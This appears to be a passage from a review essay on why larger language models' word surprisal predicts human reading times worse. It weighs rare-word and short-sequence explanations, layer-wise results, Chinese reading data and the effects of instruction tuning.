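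The leading explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. Suppose reading a word takes 200 milliseconds plus 10 for each bit of surprisal, and a reader gives "sextant" a probability of 1 in 4,096 in some sentence. That is 12 bits, so the reader takes 320 milliseconds. If a small model gives the word a probability of 1 in 2,048, the predicted reading time is 310 milliseconds. If a large model uses the previous page to give it a probability of 1 in 16, the predicted time is only 240 milliseconds.

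Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested this on four families of models and four sets of reading data. They sorted words into fifths by frequency, and the disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the rarest fifth. Early in training, models of all sizes gave similar surprisals. Later, the larger models learned to predict rare words much better than the smaller ones did, and their fit to reading times fell further. Cutting off the earlier context hurt the larger models' predictions of rare words more, so they had relied on it more.

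### Does the rare-word explanation hold up?

Larger models fit reading times worse even when they haven't memorised the test passages, many of which are online. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained three models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage, and the larger models still did worse on all five datasets. The effect grew when the researchers deliberately trained the models on the passages, so memorisation can exaggerate it.

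Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that the problem lies mostly in the last layers. They converted the activations at each layer into next-word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. When they used the best inner layer, large models fitted human data at least as well as small ones. The improvement was greatest for long and rare words, as the rare-word explanation predicts. Earlier layers were a better fit for quick measures, such as the first look at a word, and later layers for slower ones, such as a task in which readers choose between two possible next words.

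This weakens the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset and evaluated it on the same data. This favours larger models, which usually have more layers to pick from. But in several datasets, about 80% of the inner layers of most large models beat the best final-layer result in their family, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusually good layer. Larger models still did worse in several languages and on one of the choice tasks.

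Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a rival explanation that concerns context more than rare words. They suggest that reading times mostly reflect how often short sequences of words occur. The eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, and preparing that movement takes up much of that time, so readers may have little chance to use the wider context. In one family of models, the fit to first-pass reading times rose and fell during training almost exactly in step with the models' resemblance to two-word statistics (r = 0.97 and 0.99 in two datasets). But anything else that peaks early in training would also correlate highly with the fit.

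The two explanations overlap, since wider context lets a large model predict a rare word. But under the first, readers lack the model's knowledge, while under the second they may have it but move on before it can affect their eye movements.

Neither explains the newest results from Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit to total reading time for three of them. The rows are not comparable because the datasets differ in size.

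| Chinese text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and much worse on the encyclopedia passages. The largest model moved equally far from three-word statistics on the novel and the news reports, but lost only 3% of its peak fit on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. Genre may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because one of the five English datasets in the memorisation study is also a detective novel, and larger models did worse on it. The decline is therefore well established for English but not universal.

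### Predicting people and standing in for them

The results on choices and on reading are compatible because the studies use models differently. In Psych-201, the model has to predict what a person will do, including mistakes, so its results can keep improving as it gets better at prediction. In the reading studies, the model predicts the text, and researchers use its predictions in place of the reader's expectations. This works only while the model predicts text about as well as the reader does. A model may therefore get better at predicting people's choices while its expectations about text become less like theirs.

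A model could in principle estimate how hard readers find a word, even one it predicts easily itself. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) asked instruction-tuned models how much effort each word takes to process. The models' answers matched reading times less well than their word probabilities did. Prompting the models to continue sentences in simple grammar made those probabilities more humanlike, but small base models still did better. The tested models are now several years old, and newer ones may estimate reading effort more accurately.

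This distinction limits what we can conclude from convergence. If models trained on human text all approach the best possible prediction of that text, they approach something no person has reached. They will resemble people where people have learned the same regularities, as with broad categories of objects, and may outperform them where memory or time limits a person. Whether better models are more humanlike also depends on the measure. Michaelov and Levy note that better models do predict some other signs of language processing more accurately, such as the N400, a brain response to unexpected words that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears.

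### When post-training brings models closer

Post-training doesn't always make models less humanlike. Hsu and colleagues found clearly humanlike trait directions only in the larger instruct models, and Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models judged the similarity of objects more as people do. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports that instruction tuning improved the match with brain activity, but generally not with reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that tuning worsened the fit to reading times for some models and improved it for others. Tuned models were consistently worse only when compared with base models that predicted text equally well.

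Differences between the tests could explain much of this disagreement. Answering a question about similarity or staying in character requires following a request, which post-training teaches. Continuing a transcript doesn't, and it is much closer to what base models are trained to do. Post-training could therefore raise a model's scores on the first kind of test and lower them on the second without changing what the model has learned about people. The brain result is harder to explain this way, because reading a sentence involves no request.

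The trait result and the Psych-201 result can both be true of the same model. The trait result concerns how the model's activations are arranged, while the Psych-201 result concerns how well it predicts responses across hundreds of tasks, few of which have much to do with personality. Post-training also shifts a model's questionnaire answers towards desirable traits, so it could make the model's representation of how traits go together more humanlike while making its description of itself less like an ordinary person's.
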